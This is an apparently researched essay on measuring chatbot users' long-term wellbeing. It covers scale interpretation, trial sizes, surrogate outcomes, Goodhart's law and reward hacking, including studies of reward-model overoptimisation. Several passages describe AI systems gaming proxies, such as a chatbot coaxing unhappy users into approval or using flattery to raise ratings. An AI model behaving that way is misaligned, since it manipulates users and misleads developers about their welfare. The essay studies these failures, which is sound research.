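Wellbeing scores are also harder to interpret when the product being tested changes people's standards. Someone who spends months discussing with a chatbot what a good friendship involves may come to judge their own friendships more strictly and report lower satisfaction, although nothing has got worse. An assistant could also teach a user to expect less of their friends, which would raise the scores. In both cases, the product causes the treatment and control groups to use the scale differently.

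### Whether averages can be compared

Averaging answers to a happiness question assumes that each step on the scale represents the same amount of wellbeing, and this assumption can determine which version of a system scores higher. Suppose ten users of an old version all say they are "pretty happy", while of ten users of a new version, four say "not too happy" and six say "very happy". If the answers are coded 1, 2 and 3, the old version averages 2 and the new one 2.2. But if the drop from "pretty happy" to "not too happy" is twice as large as the rise to "very happy", the codes should be 0, 2 and 3, and the new version averages 1.8, below the old version's 2.

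Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed how general the problem is. Economists often treat the answers as rough readings of a hidden, continuous level of happiness that follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang point out that this can establish which group is happier on average only if the two groups have exactly equal variances. Otherwise, stretching the hidden scale can reverse the result. If hidden happiness X has mean m and variance v, then

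average of e^X = e^(m + v/2)

Suppose happiness, measured on a scale X, is normally distributed in two groups. Group A has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.44. A has the higher average on X, but B has the higher average on e^X, at e^0.72 (about 2.05) compared with e^0.6 (about 1.82) for A. Both scales put individuals in the same order, so their answers can't show which scale is correct. Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research, and in every one the data failed the conditions for ranking groups without assumptions about the scale.

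One reply is to compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes. The person in the middle stays in the middle however one stretches the scale. But a median can fail to reflect a large minority. In the example with ten users, the median user of the new version is "very happy", even though four users are "not too happy".

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, argue that the gaps between points on a wellbeing scale could be extremely unequal, but that this is unlikely. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. On a measure where 0 means equal gaps and 1 means that a single gap covers the whole scale, the average was about 0.17. They then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing to see whether each result could be reversed by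 assigning different values to the answers while keeping their order. About 25% of the results could be reversed with plausibly unequal gaps, and about 60% if the gaps could be any size.

These figures count every result that some recoding could reverse, and far fewer are actually wrong. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the most statistically significant results were very robust, while those that only just reached significance were fragile. Results from natural experiments were also more robust than those from other designs. A large randomised trial with a clear result should therefore withstand this criticism. Researchers can check by comparing the share of each version's users at or above every point on the scale. If the new version has the larger share at each point, no recoding that keeps the answers in order can reverse the result.

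The ratios between effects were much less stable than the signs of the effects. For example, estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment changed substantially with the spacing of the scale. A developer using surveys to estimate the value of sleep relative to friendship would have the same problem.

Most of this dispute also assumes that everyone turns feelings into numbers in the same way, an assumption that *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes in Bond and Lang's set-up. Differences in how people use the scale are therefore a further problem.

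### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial with 80% power and 5% significance. This means that it will detect a real effect four times out of five, and will raise a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. They express the effect d in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores differ between people. With two equal groups, the number of answers needed in each is

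n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect in standard deviations | Answers needed per group | Users per group if 2% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | about 3,150 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | about 315,000 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | nearly 2 million |

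A company measuring clicks could detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations with 39,000 users per group, since every user supplies data. If it measured wellbeing with a survey that only 2% of users answered, it would need to send the survey to fifty times as many users to detect an effect of the same size.

Measurement error further raises the number of people needed. If the effect is 0.02 standard deviations of people's true wellbeing and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, the 39,000 becomes about 46,000. Surveying the same people before and after would lower that to about 29,500 if the two scores correlate at 0.6, but each of them would have to answer twice.

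Large samples don't correct bias in who answers a survey. If a new version drives away its unhappiest users and the survey goes only to active users, the average score rises because the survey no longer counts the people who left. Sigerson and colleagues warn of a similar problem in ordinary product tests, which include too many heavy users and can miss people who don't use the product during the test.

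The largest companies could still run such trials. A user can take part in many experiments at once, and one survey answer can be used in all of them. With 500 million users and a 2% response rate, one survey would produce ten million answers, and an experiment with 1% of users in each group would get 100,000 answers per group. A developer with 100,000 users would get only 2,000 answers, and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.125 standard deviations or more.

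An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is worth looking for because it can matter across a large population. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it is an average change of 0.04 points, equivalent to one person in 25 moving by one point. No individual would notice a change of that size. But if wellbeing follows a bell curve and 10% of users fall below a threshold for concern, a downward shift of 0.02 standard deviations raises that share to about 10.36%. Among 500 million users, that is nearly 1.8 million more people below the threshold.

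The same average could also result if wellbeing fell by a full standard deviation for 2% of users and did not change for the rest. Ten million people would be much worse off, and a company could not tell this from the average alone. It would need to look at the whole distribution of answers, or at groups it had reason to worry about, and smaller groups would again raise the sample-size problem.

### Which reply deserves the credit

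A user might send a chatbot ten messages a day from early December, then report in a March survey that they are less satisfied with life than before. That single score can't show which of the chatbot's thousand or so replies, if any, contributed to the change. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of deciding which earlier actions caused a later result.

The crudest solution is to give all thousand replies the same reward and rely on having many users, since harmful kinds of reply should turn up more often among people who got worse. But if the replies together change wellbeing by half a standard deviation, and each contributes equally, a trial could detect the whole effect with 63 people per group. Detecting one reply's share, a thousandth of that effect, would take a million times as many people, or 63 million per group.

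A thumbs-up is attached to a particular reply, so it is clear which reply earned it. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, and that training then comes to rely on whatever signal is frequent and available.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot. Outside events, such as the arrival of spring or a change of job, then affect both groups similarly. If users of one version are better off months later, the developer can keep that version without knowing which of its behaviours helped. But companies rarely leave a product unchanged for that long. Sigerson and colleagues describe long experiments in which the company keeps updating the treatment, so the result reflects the combined effect of several versions. Slingshot AI tested new prompts for Ash for about 48 hours at a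 time, so a survey three months later would reflect many such changes.

Another approach is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome after each reply, and to reward the reply by how much the prediction changes. If the predicted score for three months later rises from 6.0 to 6.2 after one reply and falls to 5.9 after the next, the rewards are +0.2 and −0.3. These rewards add up to the total change in the prediction. If the developer also rewards the real outcome at the end, the extra rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Engineers call this potential-based shaping, and Anderson and colleagues stress that it helps with credit assignment but not with specifying the goal. The predictor also has to learn from real follow-ups. If the developer rewards only the predictions and drops the real outcome, the predicted score becomes the objective.

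### Predicting the outcome from early signs

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, measure tumour size because survival can take years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one forecast. The method needs one dataset from an experiment, which records the treatment and the surrogates but not the long-term outcome, and another that records the surrogates and the outcome but not the treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how the surrogates predict the outcome, apply that formula to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

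Suppose that in a survey panel, life satisfaction a year later is 0.3 points higher for each extra hour of sleep and 0.2 points higher for each extra weekly meeting with a friend. In a two-week test, a new chatbot version increases users' sleep by 0.1 hours and reduces their weekly meetings with friends by 0.3. The estimated long-term effect on life satisfaction is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or −0.03 points, and the company can calculate it fifty weeks before it could measure the effect directly.

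The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing that affects the results also determined who got the treatment. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. For two people with the same surrogates and background, knowing which treatment each received would tell a researcher nothing more about how they will fare.
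- **Comparability.** The surrogates predict the outcome in the experiment as they do in the other data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of results from a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment predicts later employment. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller.

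Jobs are a favourable case because early and later employment are the same kind of outcome. A chatbot could easily break the surrogacy assumption, for example by weakening a user's trust in their own judgement when none of the surrogates measures that trust. Researchers could not detect this failure from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results across several studies.

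Surrogacy can fail even when the surrogates carry the whole effect of the treatment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause of the surrogates and the outcome is enough to make it fail. People with secure jobs may both sleep better and be more satisfied a year later. An extra hour of sleep would then raise satisfaction by less than the 0.3 points in the example, and the index would overstate the benefit.

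In the worst case, a forecast based on a surrogate gets the direction of the effect wrong. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

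The paradox can arise when the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose a soothing chatbot raises the evening mood of the user who keeps asking whether their partner still loves them. Mood, the surrogate, rises by 1 point, and each point adds 0.2 to their satisfaction a year later. But the user also stops raising the matter with their partner, which lowers that satisfaction by 0.5. The change in mood predicts a gain of 0.2, but satisfaction falls by 0.3 overall.

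It can also arise without a second effect, if the treatment increases the surrogate mainly in people who are harmed by the increase. Suppose an extra hour of exercise a week raises wellbeing by 0.1 points for 80% of users but lowers it by 0.3 points for the other 20%, who already train too hard. If everyone added an hour, average wellbeing would rise by 0.02 points. But if an assistant sends exercise reminders and only the 20% respond, each adding an hour, average exercise rises by 0.2 hours a week and average wellbeing falls by 0.06 points.

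*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment must shift the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and treated people must do better than untreated people with the same surrogate value. The soothing chatbot fails the third condition, which nobody could check without data on the long-term outcome. A treatment that is good on average can also still harm some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work from 2021 that puts bounds on the share of individuals who are harmed even though their surrogate improves.

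Short-term results seem to reverse only rarely in commercial experiments. Most participants in a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues thought so, and in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave estimates that, after the first month, were indistinguishable from the true long-term effect. The exceptions often involve changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

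All of this evidence concerns business outcomes such as revenue and use. A short-term count of visits measures the same quantity as a long-term count, only earlier, but it doesn't measure life satisfaction. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate a surrogate without some long experiments, and that few platforms have enough of them to learn good surrogates, even for their own commercial goals.

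### Why the evidence rarely reaches training

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, use the term "alignment myopia" for focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and neglecting longer-term consequences. Researchers in psychology, education and other fields have begun to follow users over time, but their findings seldom affect how companies train models. Denton and colleagues give several reasons. Diaries and panel studies are hard to scale up. Many other things influence users' lives, so researchers struggle to trace an outcome to a particular model behaviour. The evidence also usually arrives after developers have chosen the objectives, training data and tests.

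One study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A training team would find this hard to use, because the loss developed over months of work and no single reply caused it, whereas a reward model has to score a single reply.

Denton and colleagues want new infrastructure to turn long-term evidence into training objectives, metrics and limits on training data. They do not report how often such evidence is used in training today, though Google researchers are well placed to know. Developers could use some findings without new infrastructure. For example, if studies showed that a certain kind of reassurance made people dependent, a developer could tell its raters to give lower scores to responses that contain it, without measuring any user's wellbeing.

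### The privacy objection

Critics of long-term measurement say that follow-up answers are too noisy and too sensitive to use as a training target, and that collecting them would encourage surveillance. To link an answer in March to a conversation from the previous December, a company would have to store identifiable conversations for months, along with something close to a depression score.

Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose that follow-ups be opt-in, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which may also have long-term effects on people's lives that no one audits. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but the follow-up data would still be sensitive.

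A company can compare two versions using only each person's group and score, without looking at any conversations, but to train on the outcome it needs the conversation and the score together. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first, with instruments such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, and for training only where the signals have proved valid. In either case, requiring consent makes effects harder to measure. People who volunteer may differ from those who decline, and if only 0.2% of users agree to answer, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes almost twenty million users per group.

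## How does optimising a proxy separate it from wellbeing?

A measure can stop tracking wellbeing once a company optimises it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted the mechanisms behind this into four types. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to chatbots.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A high score partly reflects luck, so the replies with the highest scores are usually worse than their scores suggest. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes a system outside the range of the data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers become too long to help. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the target are correlated only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't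 make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a system manipulates the measure, as a chatbot would if it learned to coax unhappy users into giving a thumbs-up.

Ordinary noise in the proxy only makes the user's gain smaller than the score implies, but the other mechanisms can leave the user worse off than before.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score, where

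score = value + error

The value is what the reply does for the user's wellbeing. Value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A reply that scores 3 could have a value of 3 and no error, or no value and an error of 3, but an even split is likelier than either. Since value and error behave identically, each accounts on average for half of the score, so the expected value of this reply is 1.5. With both centred on zero, the general formula is

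expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the error had three times the variance of the value, the user would get only a quarter of the value the score indicated. Ash's measured retention gain was corrected downward for the same effect.

In the normal-error columns below, the gap between score and value widens as the chatbot chooses from more drafts, but the value to the user keeps rising.

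| Drafts to choose from | Top score, normal errors | Value of chosen reply, normal errors | Value of chosen reply, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0 |

The last column replaces the normal errors with heavy-tailed ones, which means huge errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows. In this invented case, the score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000. The remaining reply contains a phrase that makes the reward model add between 10 and 1,000 points, however good or bad the reply is. Ten drafts rarely include such a reply, so with ten this reward model does better than the one with normal errors. Ten thousand drafts almost always include several, and the chatbot then sends the one with the most added points, which is no more valuable than a draft picked at random.

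Even these errors can't make the chosen reply worse, on average, than a random one if they are independent of the reply's value, because a better reply is still more likely to be chosen. The user can end up worse off than with a random reply only if the errors are related to value, and for wellbeing they probably are. Flattery and instant relief raise ratings but may harm the user over the following months. If the errors vary twice as much as the values and have a correlation of −0.8 with them, even slight optimisation for higher scores makes replies worse for the user.

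### Hours that come from somewhere else

A proxy can also lead a system astray without any measurement error. Suppose a user has four free hours in an evening, spends a of them in an app and divides the rest between sleep and friends. Let

wellbeing = 2√a + 2√(4 − a)

Wellbeing is 4 with no time in the app. It rises to about 5.5 at one hour and 5.7 at two, then falls to 5.5 at three hours and 4 at four. The company records time spent in the app, which keeps increasing even as wellbeing falls.

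If nobody yet uses the app for more than an hour and a half, time spent will look like an excellent proxy for wellbeing in the company's data. Users at half an hour, one hour and an hour and a half have wellbeing of 5.16, 5.46 and 5.61. A straight line through those points predicts about 6.8 at four hours, when the true figure is 4. A careful analyst would notice that the gains are shrinking, but a curve that levels off and never falls would fit the same data. A randomised trial that raised some users' time from one hour to an hour and a half wouldn't reveal the later fall either, because those users would be better off. Random assignment protects the company from causal Goodhart, but it gives no information about amounts of use that nobody has tried.

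The claim that wellbeing rises and then falls as people use a product more depends on two assumptions: users have a fixed number of hours to divide between activities, and each extra hour of an activity benefits them less than the last. If every hour were worth the same wherever the user spent it, wellbeing would be constant. Both assumptions are reasonable for how people spend most evenings. They fit some products less well, such as an assistant that saves its user time by finishing a tax return in ten minutes.

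The best amount of app time depends on what else the user could do. If sleep and friends were worth half as much to someone, perhaps because they have just moved to a new city, the formula would be 2√a + √(4 − a), and the best amount would be 3.2 hours. This person would be better off using the app all evening than not using it at all. A two-hour cap for everyone would suit the original user but be too low for this one, and a log of time spent would not distinguish between them.

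### A user with two minds

In the evening example, the user's wellbeing falls because the app takes too much time, but nothing explains why the user lets it. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supplies a reason. They give the user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they assume that the platform sincerely wants the user to be happy. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities describe the session:

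- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the user would get from doing something else during that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then takes another without stopping to think. They call this moreishness.

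The reflective self gets value from 1/(1 − q) items on average and is then done. But the user can leave only when the impulsive self lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those extra items give the reflective self nothing and cost W each. So, if the user opens the app at all,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v at 1.5 and W at 1, the model gives these results:

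| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

An engineer who sees sessions lengthen from 10 items to 14 can't tell whether welfare has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If p goes any higher than in the last row, the user expects to lose by opening the app and stops opening it, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero, with no gradual decline to warn the company. If the company can change only moreishness, sessions are longest at the setting where the user gains nothing.

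Moreishness isn't always bad, because it may come with something the reflective self values too. Suppose v equals 1.5 + p, so that more compelling items are also more worthwhile. Welfare then rises from 5 to about 9.7 as the average session grows from 10 items to 12, but falls to zero by 24 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to about 12 items.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content with the highest welfare, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can occur without any weakness of will. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. A chatbot that asked six questions before giving an answer it already had would be a similar case.

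Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a company can safely maximise engagement if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content for the user produces ten-item sessions, maximising engagement lowers the user's welfare by at most about 1.1 units. They compare such content to salad and the moreish kind to junk food. But a company can't observe p, q or v directly, so it has to find out which kind of content it is serving.

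Retention is only a limited guide to welfare. In the model, people come back whenever they expect to gain anything, so a returning user may have a welfare of 5 or of 0.1. Their return shows that the app is better than the alternative, but not by how much, or whether a different version would serve them better. Surveys can add information even when they are too sparse to optimise directly. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. Regretted time would be a poor thing to minimise on its own, because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

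These results depend on using the reflective self's judgement as the measure of welfare. Enjoyment that appeals only to the impulsive self counts for nothing, which a hedonist would reject. The model also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly forecasts the session. That is doubtful for anyone who opens an app out of habit or because of a notification, and if the reflective self lacks that control, welfare can fall below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out an effect of addiction: past use changes how much a person gets from using or abstaining later. This effect may be the most important factor when someone relies on a chatbot every night.

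### What happens to the goods an objective omits

An objective for wellbeing will almost certainly leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to commercial contracts, which are usually incomplete because covering every eventuality would be impossible or too expensive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the harm these omissions cause in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

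Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes revenue and engagement quality in the objective and omits diversity and community wellbeing. With an invented starting point, and assuming that no amount can go below zero, the system might go through these stages:

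| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Community | Objective | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Diversity and community wellbeing end at zero, although nobody wanted to reduce them. As long as either is above its minimum, the system can cut it and use the attention this frees to raise revenue a little. Any gain in revenue improves the score on the objective, however much diversity or wellbeing is lost.

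Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain assumptions, optimising any fixed objective that omits even one good eventually reduces total benefit below any given level, provided that the omitted good can fall far enough. They assume that people want more of every good, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs are enough to ensure the third assumption, under some technical conditions. They also assume that the system keeps optimising until the objective is as high as possible. Choosing different goods to include or using a different algorithm would not prevent the result.

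Scarcity and diminishing returns are realistic assumptions about wellbeing, but unlimited decline is less realistic. Nobody can sleep less than zero hours, so the harm from lost sleep has a limit, though it is severe. People also don't want unlimited amounts of every good, which makes the problem worse because a system that always seeks more of something can harm users by giving them too much of it, even if it takes nothing from the rest of their lives.

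Complete optimisation is the least realistic assumption, because people leave products, as they do in the model with two selves, and companies change their objectives. Goods that the proxy omits may also have some protection that the theorem doesn't account for. If well-rested users give higher ratings, training a system on ratings can favour letting them sleep, but only while this remains an efficient way to raise ratings.

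### When can a developer optimise a proxy without risk?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if some change in a system's policy, meaning how it behaves, would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a developer can optimise it to any degree without lowering the true reward.

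In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because any set of clean rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen but is worth half as much to the owner.

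Ignoring differences in importance can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen. As a rough rule, the details the designer leaves out must matter less in total than any one detail included. A proxy for wellbeing would rarely meet that condition. If the proxy is a user's mood at the end of a chat, the omitted details include their sleep, friendships and health.

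Even the safe examples are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean a room with some probability, the earlier proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom can rank a worse robot higher. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while a robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

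Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Language models choose their words by probability, so this result fits them better than the one for systems with fixed choices. If the developer chooses from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A company comparing four finished versions of a chatbot might have such a proxy, but it would have to measure wellbeing under each version to know.

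The proof assumes that reward is additive, meaning that a policy's total is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy leads to it, then adding the results. If two such sums use different weights, some trade-off will raise one and lower the other, and a system that can adjust the probabilities of its actions can make that trade-off. Wellbeing may not be additive, since it can depend on the balance between parts of a life or on the order of events. The theorem doesn't directly cover such a target, though there is no reason to think that a simple count would match it more easily than it would match an additive one.

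The definition is also very demanding, because one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. Their result rules out a general guarantee of safety, but doesn't show that any particular product will harm its users.

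### How language models overoptimise

Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimise a proxy before performance on the target falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to generate 100,000 comparisons between responses, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised versions of GPT-3 against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

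They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the original using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and took its square root, d. These curves fitted the gold scores:

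best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends down. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the best-of-n gain peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the gain is zero, and beyond that the responses are worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

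Gao and colleagues attributed the initial shortfall of the gold score mainly to regressional Goodhart. They attributed the later fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimisation produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems, and today's chatbots are far more capable than the GPT-3 models of 2022.

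Later work has extended the result. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

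√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Raising K alone therefore stops helping once it passes roughly log M. Doubling the comparisons supports an increase in K of only about 0.7, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about twice as many responses. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by just 1.4. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so for that model the evidence for slow growth is firmer than the evidence for the exact formula. The broad pattern survived when noise changed about a third of the labels.

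Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy that considers much stronger optimisation. In this model, a system that pursues outcomes over a very large range of possibilities has a high probability of performing catastrophically.

All these experiments take the gold model's judgement as the target. A chatbot's reward model is a proxy for what raters approve of, and approval is itself a proxy for what leaves people better off. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up doesn't capture is the gap between labels and what people intend. More comparisons make a reward model better at predicting approval, but they don't bring approval closer to wellbeing. When the user asks about their partner at one in the morning, a perfect reward model would still score the soothing answer higher if most raters preferred it. A company that collected more ratings and then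 optimised harder, as the newer formula would permit, could get further from wellbeing while its approval scores rose as predicted.

### How much optimisation is mild?

Most of these curves rise before they fall, so a developer can reasonably reply that optimising a decent proxy a little often helps people, and that refusing to use one would give up those benefits. In the evening example, an app that moves someone from no use to one hour benefits them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this claim. If the objective contains the goods that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the system doesn't waste resources, then small enough gains in the objective also increase the total benefit.

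The recommender example shows why. At the start, raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3 units of the limit on the sum of squares, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Such trades are worthwhile until all four goods reach 5. But the designer can rely on this only if they know which goods currently matter most, which is part of what the objective failed to capture.

The reply is even easier to defend under a looser definition of hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). The definition covers proxies that correlate with the target under the existing system, and it counts one as hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the target lower than the existing system does. For the newcomer to the city, whose best evening includes 3.2 hours in the app, moving from one hour to four raises wellbeing from about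 3.7 to 4. Time spent therefore passes this test, even though it fails the stricter one because the last 48 minutes do harm. For the user with friends nearby, the same change lowers wellbeing from 5.5 to 4, so time spent fails both tests.

Whether optimisation is mild therefore depends on both where the user starts and how far the system moves them. Another ten minutes helps someone who uses the app for an hour but harms someone who already uses it for three. After years of engagement tests, a company may have many users who are past the point where more use helps them, and even a slight further increase harms these users.

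Optimisation can also accumulate over many small steps. Each round of prompt selection for Ash offered at most four options, which is very weak optimisation, but eight rounds allow up to 65,536 sequences of choices. Noise in the tests made the real selection much weaker than that number suggests. A team that approves each step because it is small may never decide how far to go in total. It can't use retention figures to decide when to stop, because retention can keep rising after wellbeing has peaked.

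## What happened when social platforms tried to replace engagement?

Facebook and YouTube have both tried to rank posts and videos by something closer to users' interests than raw use. In some cases the company set out to make users happier but ended up measuring that goal by counting behaviour, such as comments or minutes watched. In others it asked users what they thought of particular items and trained a model to predict the answers. Both approaches assume that more use does not always mean more benefit, and fairly good evidence supports this.

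### Using more than one would choose

Economists say people have a self-control problem if they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested for this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

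The researchers randomly chose some participants to earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. In a separate random draw, they let some participants set daily limits for each app. In most cases, participants who reached a limit could not override it immediately, and any change to the limit took effect the next day.

The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly habit. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set ones that constrained their use. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. Someone who always used their phone only as much as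 they wanted would have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts their later use.

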